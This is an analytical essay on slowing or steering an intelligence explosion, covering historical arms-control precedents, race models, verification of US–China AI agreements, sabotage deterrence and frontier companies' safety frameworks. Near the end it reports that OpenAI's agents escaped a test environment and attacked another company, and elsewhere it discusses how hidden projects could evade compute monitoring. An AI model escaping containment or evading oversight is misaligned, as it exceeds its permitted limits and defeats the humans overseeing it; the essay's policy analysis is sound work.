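| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Governments, with support from chemical companies | Production cuts and trade restrictions | It has held since 1989 |

**Asilomar.** In July 1974, a group of prominent biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. As far as anybody knows, researchers everywhere complied. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. For some experiments, they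 would use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, turned these ideas into rules in 1976. A university that ignored them could lose its grants. The pause held because it was short, few laboratories could do the experiments, there was hardly any biotechnology industry to lose money, and the scientists had a practical way to continue. The NIH relaxed the rules from the late 1970s as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe. But the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, so they left out the hardest question, which was what governments might do in secret.

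**The Baruch Plan.** In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to control nuclear energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mining onward, and inspectors would look for secret projects. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

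The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its weapons first. Under Baruch's timetable, Soviet officials would have had to open their country to inspectors and give up their own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. The United States feared that it would disarm and then discover that the Soviet Union had cheated. Neither government would take the first risk, so the talks stalled, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Spies had helped the project, but Bostrom notes that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them.

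Many of the scientists who built the American bomb had supported international control, but by then, Bostrom writes, governments had taken control of nuclear policy from them. Later agreements achieved part of what Baruch wanted. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, partly because of treaties and partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make. Sandberg thinks political pressure has done more than the law to maintain this restraint.

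The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling them. The Soviet Union signed the convention and helped to oversee it, but expanded its biological weapons programme at about the same time. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people, did much of the work. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

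The convention gave nobody the right to inspect a suspicious laboratory. A country could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. It was also hard to tell weapons from medicine by looking at the equipment, because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can grow them for weapons. Still, the convention strengthened a taboo that Sandberg thinks has limited the spread of these weapons. The United States had little to lose by giving them up, since it already had nuclear weapons.

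In 1985, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century, and they later agreed to phase it out completely. Members could speed up cuts to chemicals the treaty already covered without every country having to ratify a new one. They restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. Every member state of the United Nations has joined, and the world has stopped producing nearly all of the chemicals the treaty covers.

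The Montreal Protocol worked largely because chemical companies could make substitutes. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had resisted regulation for years but came to support limits that would bind its competitors too. Scientists could also detect cheating. In 2018, they found that emissions of one banned gas were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities acted. Many of the first substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

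### Which of these features AI shares

Sandberg looked at many more attempts to restrict technologies and found that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce the rules. Most countries have successfully banned human reproductive cloning, for example, mainly because hardly anybody wants it. Bans tend to fail when people can develop a technology cheaply and out of sight, when they have strong reasons to want it, or when many parties have to cooperate.

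Training a leading AI model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. This gives governments a physical bottleneck to control, as with nuclear weapons. But a finished model is as easy to copy as other software. The US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely failed, because people could send the code across borders.

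The greatest difference between AI and the successful cases is the demand for it. Biologists at Asilomar paused research before anyone was selling products based on it, and American generals didn't need anthrax. AI companies already have huge investments and many customers, and governments expect military advantages from AI. Superintelligence also has no complete substitute. Specialised systems could provide some of its medical benefits, as Aguirre suggests, much as new refrigerants replaced CFCs, but they wouldn't satisfy a government that wants superintelligence for power over other countries.

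Automating research weakens the influence that the biologists used in 1974. They could stop the research because they were doing it themselves, and each had a reputation to protect. Sandberg observes that bans work better on research than on the use of a technology, because researchers usually work openly and want funding and prestige. Employees of AI companies still have some of this influence. If AI systems did nearly all the research, a few managers could continue it without persuading anyone else.

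The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent for an agreement between the United States and China. In both cases, the leader doesn't want to give up its lead, and the follower doesn't want an agreement that makes the lead permanent. One encouraging difference is that the United States already had the bomb in 1946, whereas nobody has a superintelligence. Both countries could therefore agree not to build one without either having to surrender it first. That opportunity shrinks as automated research gives the leader an advantage that the follower can't match, and it disappears once either country builds a superintelligence.

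The Soviet biological programme shows the danger of any agreement that relies on promises. Automated research can look much like ordinary AI work from outside, just as weapons production looked like vaccine production. Large data centres are easier to find than laboratories, but finding one doesn't reveal what its chips are being used for. An AI agreement would therefore need verification methods that the Biological Weapons Convention lacked.

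Governments could copy the Montreal Protocol's method of tightening limits as evidence improves, which would suit a technology that changes quickly. But they might have less time. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and the treaty, and the ozone layer deteriorated slowly enough for governments to correct their first limits, which were inadequate. During an intelligence explosion, thirteen years of progress might happen in less than two years.

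These cases suggest that a delay of several years is achievable while advanced AI still needs large numbers of scarce chips. They offer much less evidence that a permanent ban would work. Uranium is still hard to enrich eighty years after the Baruch Plan, but training a capable AI system takes less and less computation, so a ban would become harder to enforce each year.

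## Could rival companies and states keep to a slower pace?

Scarce chips could make a slowdown enforceable, but the companies and countries involved would still have to prefer slowing down to racing ahead. Anthropic says it would slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. The US government refuses to slow down, partly because it expects that China wouldn't, so the two countries could end up in a dangerous race even if neither wants one.

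### A race between two countries

Suppose two equally capable countries each choose whether to pace their AI development or race. A disaster is worth 0 points to both. If there is no disaster, a country gets 100 points for reaching superintelligence first, 20 for coming second and 60 for a tie. If both race, each is equally likely to come first. The chance of a disaster is 10 percent if both countries pace, 30 percent if only one races and 50 percent if both do. The table gives country A's expected score, then country B's.

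| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 54, 54 | 14, 70 |
| A races | 70, 14 | 30, 30 |

If B paces, A gets 70 points by racing and 54 by pacing. If B races, A gets 30 by racing and 14 by pacing. The same is true for B, so each does better by racing whatever the other does. They both race and get 30 points each, when they could have had 54 each by pacing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

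Now suppose both governments conclude that AI is more dangerous, and put the chance of disaster at 50 percent if one country races and 70 percent if both do. A country that races alone now expects only 50 points, so it will pace if it trusts the other to pace. Mutual restraint has become stable, but mutual racing is stable too, because a country whose rival races expects 18 points from racing and 10 from pacing. Shared fear of AI makes an agreement possible, but each government still needs a reason to believe that the other will keep it.

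Inspectors can supply that reason, and they can make restraint stable even in the first table, where neither government is so afraid. Suppose a country promises to pace but secretly races, and the other country finds out with probability q, early enough to start racing too. The cheater then expects 70 − 40q points. If q is above 40 percent, that is less than the 54 it would get by keeping its promise. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every violation, but they have to catch violations early, because a cheater with an unbeatable lead loses little by being found out. A larger prize also requires a higher q. If coming first were worth 150 points, q would have to exceed about 82 percent.

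These numbers are invented, but they show why claims about a decisive advantage matter so much. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance will demand much better inspection than one that expects a modest lead.

Companies face a similar choice, except that a government can fine or close a company that races. No higher authority could do this to the United States or China.

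### Trading safety for speed

Developers can also choose how much care to take while they race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how far competition would push developers to skimp on safety.

"Racing to the Precipice" describes a model in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The enmity e is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins, and 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

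Take the case in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal:

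s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. A high μ makes the race safer because it means skill matters much more than corner-cutting.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting μ to 1 in their formulas gives the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
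|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here, although extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because a weak and desperate team is then less likely to win. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest merging teams, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. At full enmity, though, merging five teams into two would cut the risk only from 83 to 67 percent, and it would leave fewer groups in control of the technology.

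Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak can win only by taking large risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, and its safety level is that lead divided by e. A leader 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) would choose a safety level of 0.2, giving its AI an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. With milder enmity (e = 0.5), the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.4. That is why openness does less harm in the lower half of the table, where it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

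Frontier AI companies publish test results and try each other's products, so they are nearest to the last column. Going by the model, publishing capabilities without limiting anyone could make a race worse. That isn't a reason to keep inspectors out, because inspection under an agreement would show whether rivals are keeping to the rules as well as how capable they are. The model doesn't cover this case, since each team in it chooses its safety level once and can't see or punish a rival that cuts corners.

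The model also assumes that each team knows how dangerous its own shortcuts are. A team that underestimated the danger would take even less care than the table implies.

### What rivals can see

Inspectors would mostly monitor compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends this because frontier AI requires compute, and governments can track the movement of chips and change their design. Large data centres are also easy to spot. One with 100,000 H100s needs about 150 megawatts of electricity, as well as substations, cooling equipment and a large construction site that satellites can photograph. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. A big project also employs many engineers, some of whom might talk, although automated research would reduce their number.

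Individual chips are harder to follow. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of US export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Most of these chips may well be in ordinary commercial data centres. But the range spans more than a million H100-equivalents, so inspectors would begin without a reliable count of what China should declare.

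Finding a data centre doesn't reveal whether its chips are answering customers' questions, training a new model or running thousands of automated researchers. Testing a company's public products wouldn't reveal this either, because the company may never release the systems that matter most for an intelligence explosion.

Algorithms are even harder to observe. A better training method can fit in a few pages, and a researcher can memorize it and take it to another country. Andrew Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission on China that China has growing reasons to steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), algorithms and practical know-how. One reason, according to Lohn, is that Anthropic has not released Mythos for others to try, so China would have to steal it to find out what it can do. A country that did slow its own research might therefore still gain from a rival's,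 and a company that secretly raced ahead might lose its lead if its methods leaked.

Small experiments may escape notice too, because a few dozen chips don't need a special building. Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine how much such experiments can replace full-sized ones. Inspectors will see less of the research if small experiments can replace more of the large ones.

### Six layers of verification

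*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out what inspectors would have to establish. A country declares how it has used its large collections of chips. Inspectors check that its models and their outputs came from the declared work, and that they pass whatever tests the agreement requires. They also check that the known data centres did no undeclared work and that there are no hidden ones. A cheater will exploit the weakest of these checks, so excellent monitoring of declared data centres is of little use if nobody looks for undeclared ones.

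Six largely independent layers could do this work. In principle, each could verify compliance alone, and together they would cover one another's failures.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a trace of their activity for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but using them for verification raises unsolved problems, and countries may have to replace insecure chips |
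| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips | Needs development, though existing chips could be fitted with some versions |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure things such as power use, while trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Needs development and separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to set up, but depends on how loyal the people involved are |
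| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable now, but some people may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Usable now, even without an agreement, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

The layers that are ready all depend on people, and Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective these layers are. They expect cheaters to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

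Taps could record the inputs and outputs of every rack of chips, and trusted computers could rerun a random 1 percent of the recorded jobs, chosen by inspectors. If a declared customer query produces a different output when rerun, the data centre was running something other than what it declared. A cheater who disguised 1,000 pieces of forbidden work would have about a 0.004 percent chance of escaping every check (0.99 to the power of 1,000). The method depends on making the computation exactly repeatable and on stopping the cheater from writing a declared program that secretly does the forbidden work.

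Inspectors could also limit how much data a rack may send. Answering queries takes little bandwidth, while ordinary training requires chips to exchange enormous updates. At 10 megabytes per second, sending a full update to a model with a trillion parameters would take more than a day, even at one byte per parameter. But developers are working on training methods that send smaller, less frequent updates, so the limit would have to tighten as those methods improved.

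A pact on automated research would be harder to check than a ban on large training runs. A customer-service agent and an automated researcher both run on a finished model, and both mostly read and write text and code. To tell them apart, inspectors would need to know what the agents are working on, which companies and their customers want to keep secret. Spies could also exploit a monitoring system built to verify the treaty. The usual proposal is to analyse the records inside a sealed facility that sends out little more than a verdict, but both countries would have to trust that facility.

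*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford University, concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would do this by installing specialised hardware and building a data centre that both sides had checked. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, followed by perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of each new data centre. Cost is a minor obstacle, given how much companies spend on AI. But a few years might be too long if automated research speeds up first.

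All six layers apply to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Baker and colleagues chose that scope partly to keep inspectors away from small firms and home computers, but it would leave much algorithmic research unsupervised.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States might restrain each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any state that bids for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A rival might begin by hacking into a data centre and quietly ruining a training run. If that failed, it could attack the power supply or the building itself. To keep the threat from leading to war, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to announce in advance how they would escalate, to put data centres far from cities, and to let rivals see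 enough of the work inside to avoid attacking by mistake.

In the first payoff table, sabotage would make cheating less attractive. If it reduced a detected cheater's score from 30 to 10, inspectors or spies would need to catch only about 27 percent of violations, down from 40.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as a promising alternative to racing, especially if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage was close. But it argues that sabotage could probably only slow AI progress, and warns that threats could escalate into military conflict. Better computer security would increase this risk, because states that could no longer hack into AI projects would have to threaten missile strikes, which are much harder to carry out quietly or undo.

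A software-driven intelligence explosion would be especially hard to deter this way, because it would need no new construction that satellites could detect. Outsiders would have to infer it from signs such as falling numbers of human researchers or unusually good products, and a government could hardly justify bombing a data centre on such evidence. In 2026 even the companies' own measurements were inconclusive.

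Waiting for better evidence would use up the time to act. In the faster example from the growth model (r = 1.5, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months), software improves about 18-fold in the first year and another 56-fold in the next five and a half months. A rival that took a year to be sure would have less than six months to agree on a response and carry it out, while its opponent's AI-assisted defences kept improving.

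The rival would still know where most of the chips were. Attacking them could slow the project however advanced its software was, but wouldn't destroy copies of the software kept elsewhere. Deterrence is more credible if the trigger is an event everyone can see, such as a country expelling inspectors, than if it is a level of capability that spies have to estimate. But deterrence would then depend on the inspection system it was supposed to make unnecessary.

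### How far could a hidden project get?

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified slowdown, describes in unusual detail how rivals might keep to a slower pace. In the scenario, auditors confirm that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips are in monitored sites, according to Astral Codex Ten, and China can check the United States in the same way. The chips left unaccounted for, up to 1.5 percent, could supply a secret project.

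*Additional Research for Plan A* considers a hypothetical, competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal. It gives an 80 percent probability that the effort could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that somebody finds the project later.

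That is a small share of the world's compute in 2029, but it would still make a very large computer. If each H100 performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 1.5 million of them could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run, the largest that Aguirre's plan allows, in about three weeks. The estimate is only a little more than twice the number of H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

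The AI Futures Project nevertheless gives a hidden project less than a 10 percent chance of success, because it would have to both stay secret and advance fast enough. With so few chips, it could run far fewer automated researchers and experiments than the declared projects. It couldn't easily use their best models for its research either, since auditors would be monitoring how people used them. One author thinks the deal is considerably more likely to break down or decay, and puts the chance of that before 2040 at about half.

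These judgements come from the plan's designers, who admit that they disagreed among themselves about hidden projects while writing it. They also say such projects become much more worrying if the deal starts late in an intelligence explosion. By then, a secret team could take automated researchers with it instead of developing them from scratch.

#### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A's threat to destroy a defector's new data centres could rely on kill switches held by the rival as well as on sites in third countries. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says the aim is to let a country destroy the data centres without bloodshed or starting a world war.

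This threat is more precise than sabotage under MAIM, because both governments would agree to it beforehand and build the means to carry it out. It would also give each government a weapon in disputes unrelated to AI. During a crisis over Taiwan, for instance, either side might fear that the other was about to switch off computers that its hospitals and banks depended on, and might try to disable the switches first.

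Tom Davidson, a researcher on intelligence explosions, criticises Plan A because a compute overhang would build up while the plan held back research. He calls this overhang "dry tinder". A reader commenting on his critique, which appeared in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, points out that nobody knows how quickly a defector could gain a decisive advantage, and asks whether the deal should slow chip production as well. Plan A's authors are open to a version that relies mainly on limiting compute, which they say would be easier to enforce.

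Destroying chips could also make a hidden project more important. If the project had 1 percent of the world's chips and the two governments then destroyed nine tenths of the declared ones, its share would rise to about 9 percent.

#### A more efficient algorithm

Counting chips restrains a country only while dangerous AI needs many of them. If training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a project could match today's best model with a hundredth of the compute used to train it after a little over four years. At ten times a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, it would take two years.

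A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement makes a stronger version of this objection. Researchers might discover a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Plan A would require them to publish almost everything, so every hidden project would get the algorithm at once. The reader would instead restrict research knowledge to people with security clearances and have the United States and China station officials in each other's laboratories.

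Another participant replied that this would leave both governments with the algorithm. Each could then secretly run a superintelligence, so the deal would last only if both were too frightened to do so. Kokotajlo objected that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but he was willing to consider restrictions if governments had the will and could reduce the harm.

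Plan A's main answer to hidden projects is to favour larger computers over new algorithms, because a hidden project can't copy a data centre the way it could copy an algorithm. The proposal also describes a sudden breakthrough on little compute as unlikely, since people have long looked for one. Defenders of the plan add that most algorithmic improvements work only at large scale.

This reply is reasonable for the next few years, because many past gains depended on large training runs, but it is weaker for a delay meant to last until 2040. The plan also keeps large numbers of increasingly capable AI systems running, and someone might secretly use them to search for efficient algorithms, which they could be very good at finding. An agreement that limits only chips would therefore work for a limited time, and how long depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which companies mostly don't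 disclose.

### Would the United States and China agree?

By early December 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government had publicly offered to limit how fast its AI capabilities grow. Trump had ruled out both a slowdown and joint work with China. Xi had called for human control of AI, but that is not a limit on capabilities, and a country that is behind has an obvious reason to favour rules for the leading country. Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that lawmakers in both countries were retreating from stricter proposals because each side feared falling behind the other.

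In a narrower agreement in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement set up no inspections and required neither side to give up anything it wanted.

US policy on selling chips to China is mixed. In December 2025 the Trump administration opened a way for companies to sell Nvidia's H200 chips there, and early in 2026 reports said that limits on compute might be open to negotiation at a summit in Beijing, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The administration's general policy is still to withhold the most advanced chips from China, as Feith writes for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank.

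A government could offer access to chips in exchange for monitoring. Baker and colleagues suggest that if exporters could verify how customers use their chips, the United States could replace some blanket bans with narrower conditions. China would get more compute, and American companies would earn more revenue. Feith reports that leaders of Chinese firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek describe the shortage of advanced chips as their main constraint, so the offer would have some value. China might still refuse chips that American inspectors could monitor, particularly if Chinese inspectors had no access to American data centres.

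Any deal must also settle what happens to the American lead. A dispute of this kind defeated the Baruch Plan. A severe AI accident could change what both governments want, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did with nuclear arms control. Plan A predicts that political support will grow as AI's effects become larger, but acknowledges that it may come too late. Research on verification is useful in the meantime because governments are more likely to take an opportunity for a deal if the equipment already works.

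### What would show that an agreement could be checked

Engineers have started to build some of the verification technology. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the hardware firm's own pilot, which puts network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s and recomputes samples of the work. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. The team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Its independence matters because Amodo has a commercial interest in the field.

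A larger version of the same test would provide convincing evidence. An attacking team would get several thousand chips for a few months and decide in secret whether to follow the rules. If it cheated, it might train a forbidden model or run automated researchers while pretending to serve customers. The inspectors would have to notice within weeks, without learning the company's secrets. Catching most violations could deter cheating if the prize is moderate, but not if governments expect the winner to dominate the world.

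The inspectors would also have to avoid false alarms. If they checked 1,000 data centres each month and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, there would be ten false accusations a month between two governments that already distrust each other. The trial should therefore include honest operators with broken meters and unusual workloads, and show that inspectors can clear them quickly.

American and Chinese engineers would need to take apart the same monitoring devices and agree that neither side had tampered with them. They would also need to compare manufacturers' sales records with the serial numbers of chips in declared data centres, until the missing chips were too few for a dangerous project. The number of chips such a project needs will fall as algorithms improve.

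If red teams kept managing to hide forbidden work from inspectors with full access to the racks, countries could not safely rely on an agreement about how large data centres are used. They would have to agree instead on how many chips each country may have. Chips are easier to count, but each country would have to give up much more.

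## Are existing companies, laws and governments able to steer?

To steer an intelligence explosion, a company, regulator or international body has to know how far AI research has been automated, have the power to slow that automation, and do so before the next generation of systems arrives. In early December 2026, no American or European law limited how far a company could automate AI research or how fast its systems could improve. The only such limits were ones that companies had set for themselves, so inspectors would have had no others to check.

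### What companies have promised

Frontier AI companies can see more and act faster than anyone else, because they own the records of their research and can stop a training run themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists dangerous capabilities and the precautions the company plans to take when a model reaches them. The table compares how Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* treat automated AI research.

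| Company | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress | Security and monitoring projects, and risk reports with outside review | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
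| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist exists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months running | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | As above |
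| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use | Internal councils |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same review, with tighter security | Internal councils |

Only OpenAI's Critical threshold leads to a halt. Anthropic's threshold applies earlier, when progress becomes twice as fast rather than five times as fast, but crossing it mainly commits the company to better security and more disclosure. A decision to continue needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, only if it depends largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' AI.

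It would also be hard to tell whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, which is twice as much progress in AI capabilities, not twice as much output per researcher. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. A company whose staff had become four times as productive could still be well short of that. Anthropic's two estimates of its recent acceleration on the Epoch Capabilities Index fall on either side of a doubling, so whether it had crossed the threshold would depend on the starting point it chose. Its leaders, who would have to explain any delay to investors, would also have to judge whether automation, rather than extra chips or staff, had caused much of the change.

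Anthropic also used to have a lower threshold, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy changes that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling that out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. Two weeks later, the company rewrote the whole policy and dropped the entry-level threshold. The new policy covers some of the same danger by requiring reports on whether AI systems could sabotage the company's work.

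The rewrite also weakened Anthropic's commitments. Under the old policy, the company promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone, arguing that less careful rivals would take the lead. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the remaining commitment at the automated-research threshold is to pursue the relevant goals on a public roadmap. Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, and the company can still pause whenever it likes, but it dropped the lower threshold just as its models were approaching it.

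OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025. It stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk (Axios, *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, 2025). More importantly, it reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025). OpenAI could therefore respond to a careless rival by taking less care itself, as the developers do in Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

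The halt rule for automated research also has problems. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the fivefold speed-up had lasted long enough to count. It also points out that OpenAI hasn't defined a "generational improvement" or said how many months "several" is. The other trigger, a superhuman research scientist, could apply sooner, but OpenAI would have to agree that it had built one. The critique instead proposes halting when an independent body, using METR's measurements, judges that AI systems can complete two-month tasks with a 50% success rate. That rule would be clearer, but METR already had trouble measuring tasks longer than about 16 hours with its tests.

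OpenAI's experience with its Astra model shows what happens in practice after a Critical finding. The finding concerned hacking, but the framework has the same halt rule for both abilities. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level. Eleven days later, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many Astra workloads that staff had yet to move to more secure systems. Monitoring now covered every use of Astra with tools, and staff were expected to pause any activity that they couldn't clear within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. The monitoring used about 20 percent as much compute as the work being monitored.

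OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. The company released the model to the public two days later, 27 days after it first suspected the model was Critical. OpenAI had made a real sacrifice by slowing itself down, and had acted faster than any legislature could have. But the rule requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so the company could end the halt by writing the missing standard itself.

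OpenAI has not yet reported reaching even the High level for automated research. None of the models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reached it in July. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra solved 78 percent of 41 real bugs that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, which was below the score OpenAI associates with High. In the same week, OpenAI announced that it had built an AI research intern. The two statements are compatible, since an intern may well be less useful than a mid-career engineer, but OpenAI set both thresholds and did both measurements. Outside organisations tested Astra's skills in biology and hacking, while OpenAI ran the self-improvement tests itself.

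Outsiders also disagree with OpenAI about how it applies its thresholds and who assesses the risks. In July, its agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said OpenAI needed to explain why this didn't count as Critical. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July the company also disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Outsiders can't settle either dispute without access to the company.

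In November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies share limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Shared limits would address Anthropic's worry about stopping alone. But OpenAI didn't specify the first limit or the evidence a company would need to go beyond it, and someone would still have to enforce a voluntary agreement.

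### What existing laws require

Most product laws apply when a company sells something. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines what happens when a company uses its best system only internally. Staff may use a version that complies with any request, and may let it change code or start training runs. Customers, journalists and competitors notice faults in a released product but can't do so for an internal system, so regulators depend on what the company tells them.

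California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, have nearly identical rules on internal use. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. It must review these assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, though neither law defines "extensively". It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks every quarter.

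Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains every day through February. By March it may be far more capable. But the company decides which changes are large enough to disclose, and it may treat each small one as unimportant. Officials then get a quarterly summary with the company's conclusions but not the test results behind them, and neither law gives them a way to check.

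The laws work better once something has gone wrong. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, and both states require a report within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But a report that an automated researcher has escaped would come too late to prevent the escape. California's law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report concerns, and New York's makes large developers register every two years. Each law lacks the other's provision, so combining them would be an improvement.

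Neither state can order a company to slow down. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a firm that spends billions on compute. The law is more useful for holding companies to the frameworks they publish. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework that explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. But a company can loosen its framework without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the change within 30 days.

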